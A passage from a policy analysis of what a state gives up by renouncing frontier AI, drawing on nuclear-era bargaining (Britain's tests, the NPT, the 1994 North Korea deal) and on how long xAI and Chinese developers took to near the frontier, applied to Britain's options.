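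Some historians argue that Britain could safely accept arms control once it had both the hydrogen bomb and an agreement with the United States. *‘So sophisticated and so barbarous’*, a conference paper on Britain's return to testing in 1961–62, disputes that Britain was so calculating. It finds in the archives that Britain was always reluctant to test and that Macmillan literally prayed for a ban. Both accounts could be right, because a government may dislike testing throughout and still refuse to stop until it would give up little by stopping. Under the price formula, a state gives up much less by accepting a freeze once it has already reached the frontier.

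### Did the tests win the American agreement?

The United States had refused to share nuclear weapons secrets with its allies since 1946, when Congress passed the McMahon Act. On 3 July 1958 the United States and Britain signed the Mutual Defence Agreement, which Macmillan called "the Great Prize". It allowed the two countries to exchange weapon designs and nuclear materials.

The British had reason to think that tests would help them get American secrets. Penney visited Washington at the end of 1956 and came away convinced that the Americans would share them only if British scientists knew how to make megaton weapons. Britain's atomic bomb of 1952 had won almost nothing from the Americans, who were already well ahead. When Congress changed the law in 1958, it allowed the transfer of weapon designs only to allies that had made substantial progress on weapons of their own, and only Britain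 qualified.

But the political decision came before the technical success. The Soviet Union launched Sputnik, the first satellite, on 4 October 1957, which badly shocked Washington. Six days later, Macmillan wrote to Eisenhower to propose that the two countries pool their resources. By the end of the month, Eisenhower had promised to ask Congress to change the law. At that point, Britain had tested two disappointing thermonuclear devices and one big fission bomb, and the test of 8 November was two weeks away.

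Bluff probably had little to do with it either. Dombey and Grove (1992), in *Britain's Thermonuclear Bluff*, show that reporters used an officer's briefing to write their accounts of the "hydrogen bomb" of 31 May before it went off. Those accounts may have misled newspaper readers, but they are unlikely to have fooled American experts, who had their own means of monitoring the tests.

The tests therefore look like a condition of the agreement rather than its main cause. Sputnik made Eisenhower willing, while the successful tests of November and April made it easier for Congress to agree and gave Britain something to trade. The tests also affected how much the Americans handed over. At meetings in Washington in August 1958, the Americans described nine of their weapon designs and the British described seven of theirs. Macmillan later wrote that the Americans were amazed by how much the British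 knew and so shared more than they had intended.

After the agreement, Britain adopted an American warhead design because that was cheaper than developing its own. It also bought American missiles, and soon depended on the United States for much of its arsenal instead of becoming an independent competitor. Reaching the frontier just in time had made it a favoured customer. A state that renounces frontier AI may likewise give up better access to the leaders' systems, even if it would never have sold many of its own.

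### A cut-off date already in the past

The Non-Proliferation Treaty opened for signature on 1 July 1968, eighteen months after its cut-off date for recognition as a nuclear power, so no state could rush to meet the deadline. The treaty recognised the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain, France and China, which had tested a weapon in October 1964. In return for renouncing nuclear weapons, the other members received a right to civil nuclear technology and a promise that the nuclear powers would negotiate in good faith towards disarmament.

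*Threatening Proliferation* (Volpe, 2018) describes how American allies tried to use their potential to build nuclear weapons to win concessions from Washington. At various times West Germany, Italy, Australia and South Korea demanded military assistance and defence commitments, and Japan wanted the return of Okinawa. The table compares four states that could have built a bomb in the 1960s or soon after with two that could not.

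| State | What it wanted | What it got | Signed | Ratified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sweden (could build) | A full test ban and disarmament by the nuclear powers | The promise to negotiate | August 1968 | January 1970 |
| West Germany (could build) | A say in NATO's nuclear planning and protection for its civil industry from intrusive inspectors | A permanent seat in NATO's Nuclear Planning Group and a large role for European inspectors | November 1969 | May 1975 |
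| Italy (could build) | Military assistance and a treaty of limited length | An initial term of 25 years and the same inspection arrangement | January 1969 | May 1975 |
| India (could build) | A guarantee against nuclear attack, above all by China | A general UN Security Council resolution | Never | Never |
| Ireland (could not) | A halt to the spread of nuclear weapons | The treaty itself | July 1968 | July 1968 |
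| Mexico (could not) | A duty on advanced states to share civil technology | A clause to that effect | July 1968 | January 1969 |

As the price formula predicts, Ireland ratified on the day the treaty opened and Mexico within seven months, while West Germany and Italy did not ratify until 1975. The treaty's 25-year term also matters because, in the worked example, a limited term is a large concession to a government that expects its chance to last for decades. Italy and West Germany did not want to give up a nuclear option forever. The members made the treaty permanent in 1995.

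Sweden fits this pattern less well. Its scientists had worked on a bomb since 1945, and it was at least as close to having one as Italy was, yet it signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty within two months in return for a promise with no deadline. By then its government had largely decided that a bomb was not worth the money it would take from the rest of the armed forces. A state close to having a bomb can accept little in return for renouncing it if it no longer thinks the bomb is worth the cost.

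India was the opposite case. It had fought a war with China in 1962, and China tested a bomb two years later, so India valued the option to build its own more than anything the nuclear powers would offer. It exploded a device in May 1974. This was after the treaty's cut-off date, so India could not be recognised as a nuclear-weapon state, and supplier countries restricted nuclear trade with it for decades. In 2008 they exempted India from those restrictions, although it had never signed the treaty. Missing the cut-off deprived India of status and technology but did not make its weapons useless.

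A state's distance from a bomb is therefore a guide to the most it could ask for, but what it actually asked for also depended on its enemies, allies and budget. West Germany and Italy already had American nuclear protection through NATO, which reduced the value of a bomb of their own, while India had no comparable protection.

Coe and Vaynman argue that the bargain held because the superpowers worked together to force some states to comply, which was feasible only when most states complied voluntarily. On this account, the superpowers gained more from distant states' signatures than those states could demand in return, because each signature left fewer holdouts to coerce. But the superpowers enforced the rules unevenly. In an H-Diplo/ISSF roundtable, Brands points out that other considerations sometimes overrode non-proliferation, as with Pakistan.

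### When a nearly nuclear state has most leverage

A state that renounces the bomb should get at least as much in return as it gives up. How much it can get depends on what the other side will offer for its promise, and scholars disagree about how that changes as a state gets closer to having the bomb.

In his doctoral dissertation, *Proliferation Persuasion* (Volpe, 2015), the political scientist Tristan Volpe argues that a state's leverage peaks partway to a bomb, when it first acquires the technology to enrich uranium or extract plutonium. Before that, a threat to build a bomb is hard to believe. After it, each further step strengthens the threat but makes a promise to stop less credible. The state has to accept more intrusive limits to convince anyone, and a mature programme is harder to wind down because many institutions and careers depend on it.

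The main successes Volpe identifies are Japan in the 1960s and North Korea in 1994, both of which he says bargained from a low level of capability. By 2007, North Korea had tested a weapon and was reluctant to do what would have made its promise convincing. Volpe argues that Iran shows a state with advanced capability can still reassure the other side if it gives up a lot at the start for modest rewards. His *Leveraging Latency* (2023) widens the study to seven decades and finds that some states won concessions from the superpowers this way, but many others failed.

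Bas and Coe (2018), in *Give peace a (second) chance*, seem to reach the opposite conclusion. In their theory, deals are most likely either early, when a programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success, and unlikely in between. They start from the premise that a deal is possible only if the alternative is a costly conflict. In their earlier model, from *A Dynamic Theory of Nuclear Proliferation and Preventive War* (2016), the rival responds to the lack of a deal by watching the programme and waiting to attack until a bomb seems imminent.

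In an early deal, the threat of sanctions deters the state from cheating, while in a late one the threat is immediate attack. Attack is a stronger deterrent, but by then the state is also closer to having nuclear weapons and has to be offered more. A government that expects a generous late offer therefore refuses the early one and keeps building. Bas and Coe tested these predictions against past nuclear deals and found support for them.

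The two theories conflict less than they appear to, because Volpe's halfway point comes after years of work, at a stage only a few dozen countries have ever reached, and a rival might well count it as late. They disagree about what happens after that point. Volpe expects a deal to become harder to get as the state keeps advancing, because its promise becomes less believable, while Bas and Coe expect a nearly finished state to get better terms, because the threat of war makes its promise believable.

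The answer for AI therefore depends partly on how the leaders would enforce a treaty. If they could detect cheating quickly and punish it severely, Nearland could expect generous terms. If not, the leaders might offer Nearland little even though it gave up a lot, and there might be no terms that both sides would accept.

*The IAEA Solution* (2022), a preliminary paper by Stafford and Trager, models a technology race in which a leader shares some discoveries with a laggard that agrees not to pursue the most dangerous technology. If ordinary advances bring small benefits, a laggard that is far enough behind can be persuaded not to compete. If they bring large benefits and the prize for coming first is also large, the two sides avoid a race only if the laggard is close enough to force the leader to make a deal. A state that is very far behind may then get no offer, even if its government expects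 AGI to be far off and would want one.

### What the 1994 deal with North Korea bought

North Korea first renounced nuclear weapons when it joined the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1985, before anyone offered it separate compensation for doing so. In 1993 it announced that it would withdraw. The next spring it unloaded fuel containing enough plutonium for several bombs from its reactor at Yongbyon, and the United States considered bombing the site.

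The two governments signed the Agreed Framework on 21 October 1994. North Korea agreed to freeze and eventually dismantle its graphite reactors and plutonium plant. In return it would get two modern reactors with a combined capacity of about 2,000 megawatts, by a target date of 2003. Until the first was ready, it would receive 500,000 tonnes of heavy fuel oil a year. The United States also offered steps towards normal relations and an assurance that it would not threaten or use nuclear weapons.

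The consortium that ran the project estimated that the two reactors would cost about $4.6 billion, and South Korea and Japan agreed to pay most of it. The reactors that North Korea gave up, including two unfinished ones, would have produced about 255 megawatts. The new reactors were meant to produce nearly eight times as much. Most of the payment was for stopping North Korea from making plutonium and for avoiding a war.

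It is hard to say which theory the deal supports. Volpe uses it as an example of early bargaining. But it also looks like one of Bas and Coe's late deals, because North Korea seemed close to a weapon, the United States was considering an attack, and the terms were generous.

The plutonium freeze held for eight years. The rest of the deal went slowly, and builders did not pour the first concrete for the new reactors until August 2002. That October, American officials accused North Korea of running a secret programme to enrich uranium, a second route to the bomb. The fuel shipments stopped, North Korea expelled the inspectors and restarted its reactor, and in January 2003 it again announced that it was leaving the treaty. The consortium never finished the new reactors, and North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon on 9 October 2006.

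People still disagree about whether North Korea always meant to cheat or whether the delays gave it a reason to. Volpe advises Washington to deliver the promised benefits for as long as a deal lasts, so that the other side has no excuse to break it. The North Korean deal also had a structural weakness, because it postponed the largest benefit and the full dismantling of the old reactors for years. Each side had to keep trusting the other while holding back what the other most wanted.

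### Where the nuclear comparison fails

North Korea first tested a nuclear weapon 61 years after the United States did, and its weapons still deter attack. In the price formula, nuclear weapons have no arrival date. A distant state that starts late has to spend more and wait longer, but the weapons are still useful when it gets them. A late AGI, by contrast, may be worth very little, especially if the leaders have used theirs to pull further ahead. If timelines are short, the nuclear record therefore overstates what Farland gives up, though it is a better guide if they are long.

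Timelines also change the value of a deal that breaks down. Eight years of restraint delayed North Korea's nuclear programme but left it able to build a bomb later. In the worked example, the chance that AGI arrives within eight years is about 84 per cent under short timelines and about 21 per cent under long ones. Under short timelines, a state that kept to an AI treaty for eight years and then left would usually be too late, unless the treaty had also slowed the leaders.

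Governments deciding whether to build nuclear weapons did not have to forecast when the technology would arrive. Britain did not know when a test ban would come, but its diplomats were helping to negotiate one and could ask for more time. States considering the Non-Proliferation Treaty knew the cut-off date exactly. So neither episode can show whether two governments with equal engineering ability would ask for different things in return for renouncing a technology because they believe different forecasts of its arrival.

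Stafford and Trager also point out that AI research produces useful results along the way, in areas from defence to marking homework, whereas an almost finished nuclear weapon has little value. The Non-Proliferation Treaty could require states to give up the bomb and still offer them nuclear power. An AI treaty would have to restrict systems that are themselves commercial products, so lost income and skills would make up more of what a state gave up than they did for Sweden or Italy.

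## How long catching up has taken: Chinese developers and xAI

The worked example assumed that Nearland could reach the frontier in two years. The best evidence on how long it would actually take comes from companies that started late. xAI in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot AI in China all began in 2023, the year OpenAI released GPT-4. xAI spent enormous sums and nearly caught up with the leaders after a little over two years. The two Chinese companies, with far less computing power, got within months of the frontier but have not closed the remaining gap.

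### xAI got there, but staying is harder

Elon Musk founded xAI in March 2023 and recruited its first researchers from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and other leading laboratories. The company raised about $12 billion from investors in 2024 and another $20 billion in January 2026. In June 2025 Bloomberg reported that it was spending about $1 billion a month, a figure Musk disputed. xAI spent much of the money on chips and buildings. It built its first large data centre, Colossus 1 in Memphis, in 122 days, according to The Tech Capital (2026). Critics allege that it ran gas turbines there without permits.

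xAI first came close to the best with Grok 4, which it released on 9 July 2025, 28 months after its founding. The Epoch Capabilities Index combines the results of many benchmarks into one score. On that index Epoch AI gives Grok 4 147.4 points, level with o3, which OpenAI had released twelve weeks earlier. Four weeks after Grok 4, OpenAI moved further ahead with GPT-5, at 150 points. Epoch AI's estimates of training computing power, which it labels speculative, suggest that xAI used seven or eight times as much for Grok 4 as OpenAI used for GPT-5. Money can apparently make up for a lack of experience, but at a poor exchange rate.

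SpaceX, another of Musk's companies, acquired xAI in February 2026. In May it agreed to lease Anthropic all of Colossus 1, with more than 220,000 chips and 300 megawatts of power (Axios, *How Elon grew to love Anthropic*, 2026). Wharton professor Ethan Mollick, quoted in Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*, saw the deal as a blow to Grok's chances of remaining a frontier model. Leicht (2026), in *The Moonshot*, read it as a sign that even companies close to the frontier see no business case for being second best.

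There is a less dramatic explanation for the lease. Willison (2026), in *Notes on the xAI/Anthropic data center deal*, quotes Musk as saying that training had already moved to a newer site, Colossus 2. The old site was also poorly suited to training large models because it mixed several types of chip, according to Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design couldn't be used*. xAI is still trying to compete at the frontier. A pseudonymous analyst, scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, lists it among the American companies working on models with about ten trillion parameters, but uses only Anthropic, Google and OpenAI to represent the American frontier. Whatever the reason for the lease, xAI used its first cluster for frontier training for less than two years.

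The price formula has a single programme cost, K, and leaves out the cost of staying at the frontier. That matters little if a state can pay for each new generation of models out of sales. It matters a great deal if the prize is strategic, because the state then has to hold its position until AGI arrives. Suppose that staying level costs Nearland 2 points a year, a tenth of what its programme cost. Under short timelines it would pay this for about three years on average, and the value of its option would fall from 43 points to about 38. Under long timelines it would pay for about 33 years, and the value would fall from 74 to about 9. (Like the original example, this ignores discounting.)

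### The Chinese lag since DeepSeek

DeepSeek grew out of a hedge fund that already owned thousands of AI chips. In January 2025, eighteen months after its founding, it released R1, which worked through problems step by step like OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had released a preview of o1 only four months earlier. By contrast, developers of open models had taken more than a year to match GPT-4, according to *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?*, which adds that R1 did not fully catch up.

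DeepSeek and its Chinese rivals have done all this under American export controls, which have restricted their access to the best AI chips since October 2022. Their lag has varied. On Epoch AI's index, an updated R1 released in May 2025 scored about as well as the best American model had a little over five months earlier. The lag was three to four months for a model that Alibaba released in July 2025 and nearly eight months for DeepSeek-V3.2 in December. Some of this variation comes from the timing of releases, since the lag grows with every new American model until a new Chinese one shortens it.

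In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) pointed to tests of front-end coding in which it beat the newest models from Anthropic and OpenAI. Stanford's AI Index had already put the gap between the top American and Chinese models at 2.7 per cent, according to Caixin Global's *US and China Reach Near Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). But a small gap in scores can still mean a lag of months, because a few points near the top of a test can take that long to gain. Zvi, in *On Kimi K3*, judged the model to be at least four months behind overall and probably six. Qian, in *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, observes that evaluations have put Chinese models behind all year while people have kept describing China as catching up.

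The lag may now be growing. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, published on 27 November, attributes this to tighter US rules on Asian data centres that rent chips to Chinese companies, and to American developers making their models harder to copy. Zhipu AI, which makes the GLM models, has reportedly delayed its releases because of the tighter rules. On an index run by the company Artificial Analysis, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 scores 65 and the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scores 47.

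### Why the estimates differ

Two government bodies also measure the lag. The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro in the spring (CAISI, 2026), and the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) published *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* in July. Open-weight models, or open models for short, are those that anyone can download and run.

| Source and date | What it compares | Lag |
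|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, average since 2023 | Chinese and American models, general ability | 7 months (range 4 to 14) |
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | Open and closed models, general ability | 3 months |
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro and American models, five fields | About 8 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | Open and closed models, general ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 4 to 7 months |
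| scaling01, July 2026 | Kimi K3 and American models, general ability | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Open and closed models, cyber only | 6 to 7 months |
| Tom's Hardware, November 2026 | Chinese and Western models, if controls bite | Up to 9 months |

Epoch AI's seven-month and four-month figures are compatible. The first is an average over three years, including a time when China was 14 months behind, while the second covers only models released since January 2026. They also cover different developers, since the first is for Chinese models and the second is for open models. Most leading open models are Chinese, but OpenAI has released one too, and some of Alibaba's best models are closed.

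AISI's figure is about hacking, and AISI warns against drawing conclusions from it about anything else. The lag also varies by hacking task. On short exercises, such as finding a flaw in a program, the best open model in July matched closed models that were four months older. On a simulated attack on a company network, which would take a human expert about 20 hours, it matched one almost seven months older. The gap had narrowed from the six to ten months AISI measured through most of 2025, but AISI had not yet tested whether open models could repeat the large jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), a joint British and American test, soon provided the first evidence, finding that K3 performed well below the newest American models.

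The choice of tests can change the estimated gap by months. On DeepSeek's own published benchmarks, V4 Pro looked about two months behind. CAISI chose its own tests in advance, including some that no developer could have trained on, and estimated a gap of eight months. *How far behind are open models?* likewise found that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. It adds that private tests may overstate the gap, because testers who want to keep their questions secret often run Chinese models through outside hosting companies, which may serve the models badly.

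All the figures in the table measure how long ago the leaders were as good as the follower is now. A government that wants to catch up needs to know how long the follower will take to match what the leaders have now. The analyst scaling01 put the first figure at about five months for Kimi K3, but gave central estimates of 8.6 to 11 months for how long after the release of Mythos Preview a Chinese developer would match it. Epoch AI's comparison of open and closed models shows the same pattern. A four-month lag corresponds to 8 points on its index, and the frontier has taken almost seven months on average to gain that much.

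Even the longer figure doesn't measure how long catching up takes, because the leaders keep improving their models. Epoch AI finds that every model at the frontier since 2023 has been American, so DeepSeek and Moonshot have not caught up in more than three years of trying.

### What makes catching up faster

ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?* estimates that Chinese developers are six to seven months behind US developers, and would be 13 to 14 months behind if they couldn't imitate them. If that is roughly right, imitation halves the lag, but even without it Chinese developers would be little more than a year behind with their own researchers, money and chips. A newcomer would first have to assemble these resources.

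Knowing what works is one thing that helps followers catch up. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, although the developers had published little about how they built it. Several companies likewise built reasoning models within months of o1. But a follower still has to run experiments to find out which details matter and then train the model for perhaps three months, while the leaders keep advancing. MiniMax and Zhipu, two Chinese companies that copy a good deal, still use much more computing power on experiments than on their final training runs.

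Developers that are behind can gain unpublished knowledge by hiring staff from the leaders, but the leaders can also hire from them and can usually pay more. Junior researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic earn about twice as much as their counterparts at DeepSeek, even after adjusting for the cost of living.

Distillation, or training on a stronger model's answers, probably helps more than either. Anthropic has accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of distilling Claude. Distillation can work with little data. About 4 billion tokens (fragments of text) are enough to pass on much of the ability of DeepSeek's R1, and MiniMax may have collected 100 billion from Claude.

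How much computing power distillation saves is uncertain. The smaller models that DeepSeek distilled from R1 reached a given score on a mathematics test with at least hundreds of times less computing power, but on a test of graduate-level science the saving was only several-fold. Olmo 3, an open model whose makers used distillation among other methods, beat the best open models of its size after training on a sixth as much data. Anson Ho of Epoch AI guesses that distillation cuts the computing power needed several-fold across a broad range of abilities. That would not make up for the shortage at MiniMax and Zhipu, which together had roughly a tenth of Anthropic's computing power in 2025. Distilled models also get worse as they get smaller, and a follower still has to do its own large-scale training by trial and error.

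Better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach any fixed level of capability. By Epoch AI's estimates, DeepSeek trained V3.2 in 2025 with a fifth of the computing power that OpenAI had used for GPT-4, and V3.2 scores 20 points higher. In January 2026, six and a half months after Grok 4, Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 slightly outscored it with about an eighty-sixth of the computing power. This comparison exaggerates the savings from following, because Grok 4 was probably inefficient for its size and the estimate of its computing power is speculative. Still, a follower content to be half a year late can clearly use a small fraction of the leaders' computing power. Matching the leaders is harder, because they also use the better algorithms and have more computing power to run them on.

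### What makes it slower

Computing power at the frontier grows quickly. Epoch AI estimates that xAI used about 24 times as much to train Grok 4 as OpenAI had used for GPT-4 some 28 months earlier. Stanford HAI estimates that the world's capacity has grown 3.3-fold a year. If the leaders' capacity grows at that rate, a state that orders enough chips for today's frontier and takes two years to install them will have less than a tenth of what it needs to match the frontier by then.

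A latecomer also needs electricity and chips. The fastest construction of a frontier data centre so far took about four months, according to Finke (2026) in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*. The fastest planned schedule for one that draws a gigawatt, more than three times the power of Colossus 1, is twelve months. Both timelines depend on the builder being able to get chips. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* says the United States has roughly 16 times China's AI computing power, and argues that China could not keep up without American help. Some Chinese companies have rented chips abroad, but they can do so only as long as the chips' owner and the US government allow it. Even Anthropic has this problem, since Musk has reserved the right to take Colossus 1 back if he thinks Anthropic's AI is harming humanity.

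Secrecy slows imitation because followers can distil only the models they can access. Anthropic's employees were using Mythos Preview six weeks before the company announced it, and even then only selected partners got access. Developers now also hide the reasoning their models produce before answering, which is the most useful part to copy. ChinaTalk reckons that if American companies held every model back for an extra six months, Chinese developers would lose about six months of fresh models to learn from, and the true gap might stay the same or widen.

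AI that speeds up its owner's research is the hardest obstacle to measure. A leader can run more copies of a better model on its research than anyone else can, so its lead could grow even if every developer's share of the chips stayed the same. *Keeping up with the GPTs* judged in April that the gains were perhaps noticeable but not yet decisive, and expected that to change within a few years.

The best evidence that it has begun to change is METR's estimate that Anthropic is progressing at about twice its historical rate. That estimate moved the AI Futures Project's forecast in November. The trends that scaling01 fitted in July also suggest this, with Anthropic's models gaining 25 index points a year, against about 14 each for OpenAI's and Moonshot's. But without Mythos Preview the figure for Anthropic was 18, and Mythos may simply be a much larger model.

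On the other side, Epoch AI finds that the frontier as a whole has risen in a straight line, by 14 points a year since September 2024. If AI were already compounding its makers' progress, one would expect the line to bend upwards. The followers' lag also shows no clear trend between 2025 and the summer of 2026. Epoch AI's general figure for open models rose from three months to four, while AISI's cyber figure fell. Chips and distillation offer other explanations for the more recent signs that the lag is widening. Followers benefit from AI's help too, since any laboratory can download Kimi K3, which is about as good as Anthropic's Fable 5 at writing the low-level code that makes experiments run faster. AI is probably speeding up Anthropic's progress by now, but this has not yet visibly increased the followers' lag.

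A leader that speeds up could pull far ahead without the calendar lag growing much. Suppose a follower is seven months behind and both sides advance at the same speed until the leader doubles its speed. A year later, the follower is only nine and a half months behind, measured from when the leader was at the follower's current level. But at its own speed, the follower would need 19 months to reach the leader's current level, even if the leader stopped. Zvi made a similar point about Kimi K3, which was fewer months behind than earlier Chinese models although "the months are denser now".

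### How long a state would need

Both cases suggest that getting close to the leading developers is quicker than drawing level with them. Meta's case shows that catching up can be much quicker for a developer that already has the computing power. Meta set up a new laboratory in mid-2025 after its earlier models disappointed, and hired heavily from its rivals. Nine months later, its Muse Spark model was level on Epoch AI's index with a model that Anthropic had released two months earlier. Building up inputs such as computing power seems to take longer than learning how to use them.

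Most states do not have those inputs. Chinese developers could draw on companies such as Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance and on a large pool of talent, since more than half of the world's top AI researchers took their first degree in China. xAI had a founder who could raise billions in one round, and it could buy American chips without an export licence. A government has to persuade a parliament to pay, find a site, connect it to the grid and possibly get Washington's approval to buy the chips. It would also compete for researchers with companies that can offer them shares.

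Nobody has measured how long a state would take, so any range is an inference from a few companies. Three to five years seems a reasonable estimate for a near-frontier state that started now to match the best developers, with two to three years to get within about a year of them. The lower end of the first range, three years, is xAI's 28 months plus about eight for public decisions and construction. The five-year figure allows for larger training runs than xAI needed in 2025 and at least one failed run. The true figure is more likely to be near five years, because xAI and DeepSeek are late starters that did well, and those that did badly attract less attention.

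The range assumes that the state can buy chips and hire from the leaders, and that the leaders do not speed up. If any of these assumptions fails, the state may never catch up, as the Chinese companies' three years without drawing level suggest. A state that starts further back has more to copy, as in Gan's model, and the cost of reaching any fixed level of ability keeps falling. But these advantages help less with closing the last few months of the gap, when there is little left to copy.

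Nearland gives up less by renouncing frontier AI if catching up takes three to five years instead of two. Under short timelines, the value of its option falls from 43 points to between 11 and 30. Under long timelines, it falls only slightly, from 74 to between 67 and 72, before subtracting any cost of staying at the frontier. The longer catch-up time matters most to a government that expects AGI soon. Such a government might get more from fast following, which costs far less and would bring results sooner. A treaty that barred only training at the frontier would still allow fast following.

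## The United Kingdom

Britain is close to the frontier in researchers but far from it in computing power. Google DeepMind, one of the few laboratories that train frontier models, is based in London. But Google bought it in 2014, so an American company decides what it builds and who may use its models. Schwab and colleagues count Britain among the jurisdictions that host no frontier developer, which makes sense only if they treat DeepMind as American.

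### How near Britain is

Britain has more than 5,800 AI firms, and its start-ups raised roughly £6 billion in 2025, according to City AM's *UK launches £500m Sovereign AI fund as Kendall backs 'British winners'*. A British frontier programme could therefore recruit many of its engineers at home, though it would have to outbid Google for the best.

Britain hosts about 4 per cent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only about 0.1 per cent, according to the Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). Foreign cloud companies own and operate most of the rest. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, warned that servers in British data centres could become unusable if those companies or their governments restricted access.

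The UK government has opened a supercomputer in Bristol, Isambard-AI, and committed £2 billion to expand capacity twentyfold by 2030, according to its *AI Opportunities Action Plan*. But if world capacity keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, it will grow nearly 120-fold in four years, and a country whose capacity grew only twentyfold would end up with about a sixth of its present share. A new £750 million national supercomputer will not be ready until 2030, according to the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *A decisive shift to power British AI*.

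British industry has long paid some of the highest electricity prices in the developed world, but a programme that spends billions on chips could absorb them. Each extra penny per kilowatt-hour adds nearly £90 million a year to the bill of a one-gigawatt data centre. Getting a grid connection quickly is probably harder. In his October Budget the chancellor, John Healey, offered data-centre operators priority connections, and permission to generate power on site where necessary, if they create jobs and invest in local communities (CNA's *UK's Healey offers grid access incentives for critical data centres*).

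The main British effort to back domestic AI companies is the Sovereign AI unit, a £500 million state venture fund that made its first investments in April 2026. According to the UK Sovereign AI Fund's *Backing British AI Startups*, it usually invests £1 million to £10 million in a company and can add up to a million GPU hours (hours of work by a single AI chip). If each chip does 400 trillion useful operations a second, a million hours comes to about 1.4 × 10<sup>24</sup> operations, a seventieth of the threshold Schwab and colleagues use for a frontier developer.

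Healey's Budget added £140 million for Sovereign AI, including £80 million for research contracts with British companies. *Budget Bytes* (2026), by the trade body techUK, called the money modest by global standards. The original fund and the new money total about $880 million, less than xAI reportedly spent each month in 2025.

No British-owned company appears to be training a frontier model. In November the Sovereign AI unit helped fund Fractile, a chip designer that investors valued at over £5 billion, according to the Cabinet Office's *Sovereign AI and British Business Bank invest in British firm*. The unit has also given supercomputer time to Cosine, which calls itself an AI lab, but far less than frontier training needs.

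The government is also funding two laboratories, at Oxford and University College London, which will share up to £60 million to look for cheaper ways of building AI. In the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *UK backs new AI labs to make technology cheaper*, Jakob Foerster, who leads the Oxford laboratory, says Britain cannot win just by trying to outspend the largest companies. A breakthrough at either laboratory could shorten the time Britain needs to catch up, though the leaders could also adopt the method if it were published.

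Three to five years seemed a reasonable time for a near-frontier state to catch up if it committed fully. Five to seven years looks more realistic for Britain alone, because it controls so little computing power. The Oxford researchers doubt that any middle power could reach the frontier on its own.

### The cut-off of June 2026

At the start of June 2026, relying on American AI looked safe enough. Anthropic had just given partner countries access to Mythos and was about to release the more limited Fable to the public. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) had helped test Fable's safeguards. President Trump had signed an order creating a voluntary scheme for the government to vet new models before release, according to Gulf News' *Anthropic pulls AI models over US security concerns*.

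On Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a letter from Howard Lutnick, the US commerce secretary. Until further notice, the company would need a licence to give Fable or Mythos to any foreign national anywhere in the world. Lutnick threatened criminal and civil penalties and gave no reason, according to Business Standard's *Howard Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models*.

The order covered foreigners living in the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. To be sure of complying, the company switched both models off for every customer, including Americans, but kept its older models available. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the company believed officials had learned of a way around Fable's safeguards, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix the flaws in it. It added that other public models,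 including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could do the same. Anthropic had an obvious interest in playing down the danger, but the government offered no public account of its own.

Anthropic's engineers met officials the following Monday. Zafar (2026) reports in *Anthropic Restores Claude Mythos and Fable Access* that by 1 July the Commerce Department had lifted the controls but still had not explained them. The Oxford Martin School wrote on 9 July that the restrictions had been only partially lifted, but Winter-Levy and colleagues wrote in October that Washington had removed them.

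The interruption lasted less than three weeks, and customers could use slightly older models, so the direct harm was probably small. But it meant that governments could rely less on being an American ally. Lutnick made no exception for Britain, even though British officials had helped to test the model. Hosting the models in British data centres would not have helped either, because the order applied to people by nationality, wherever they were. The interruption may have ended quickly because it also cut off American customers. An order that spared them would be easier for Washington to keep in place.

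On 7 July the House of Commons science committee warned that Britain might not be able to count even on its allies for access to technology. eWeek's *UK AI Sovereignty Warning Exposes Risk of US Model Dependence* notes that the committee does not want Britain to build every part of AI at home. But the technology secretary had told the committee that she wanted sovereign capability in frontier models, among other things, according to Beyond the Vote's *Science, innovation and technology Committee*.

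A greater risk of being cut off raises V, the prize in the formula. If the June episode raised V from 100 to 120, the value of the option for a state five years from the frontier would rise from 11 to 18 points under short timelines and from 67 to 84 under long ones. The increase is smaller for Britain because it would have to build its substitute with American chips, which Washington can also restrict.

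### Build, buy access or press for a halt

The table applies the worked example to Britain, with the same prize of 100 and programme cost of 20. The last column also includes a cost of 2 points a year for keeping up with the leaders until AGI arrives.

| Years Britain would need | Short timelines | Long timelines | Long timelines, if it has to stay level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 30 | 72 | 8 |
| 5 | 11 | 67 | 7 |
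| 7 | 0 | 62 | 5 |

Building is therefore a poor bet for Britain if AGI is close, but a good one if AGI is far off and the main benefit is income earned before it arrives. It would also cost far more than Britain spends now. In September a group of technology executives asked the government for at least £20 billion over five years (Woollacott, 2026, *UK tech execs call for £20 billion investment in sovereign AI*). That is about $27 billion, somewhat less than xAI raised from investors between the start of 2024 and January 2026. The executives wanted much of it spent on computing power, data centres and networks for government, defence, universities and industry, so even their plan would not pay for a serious attempt at the frontier. The Oxford researchers would rather build with other middle powers.

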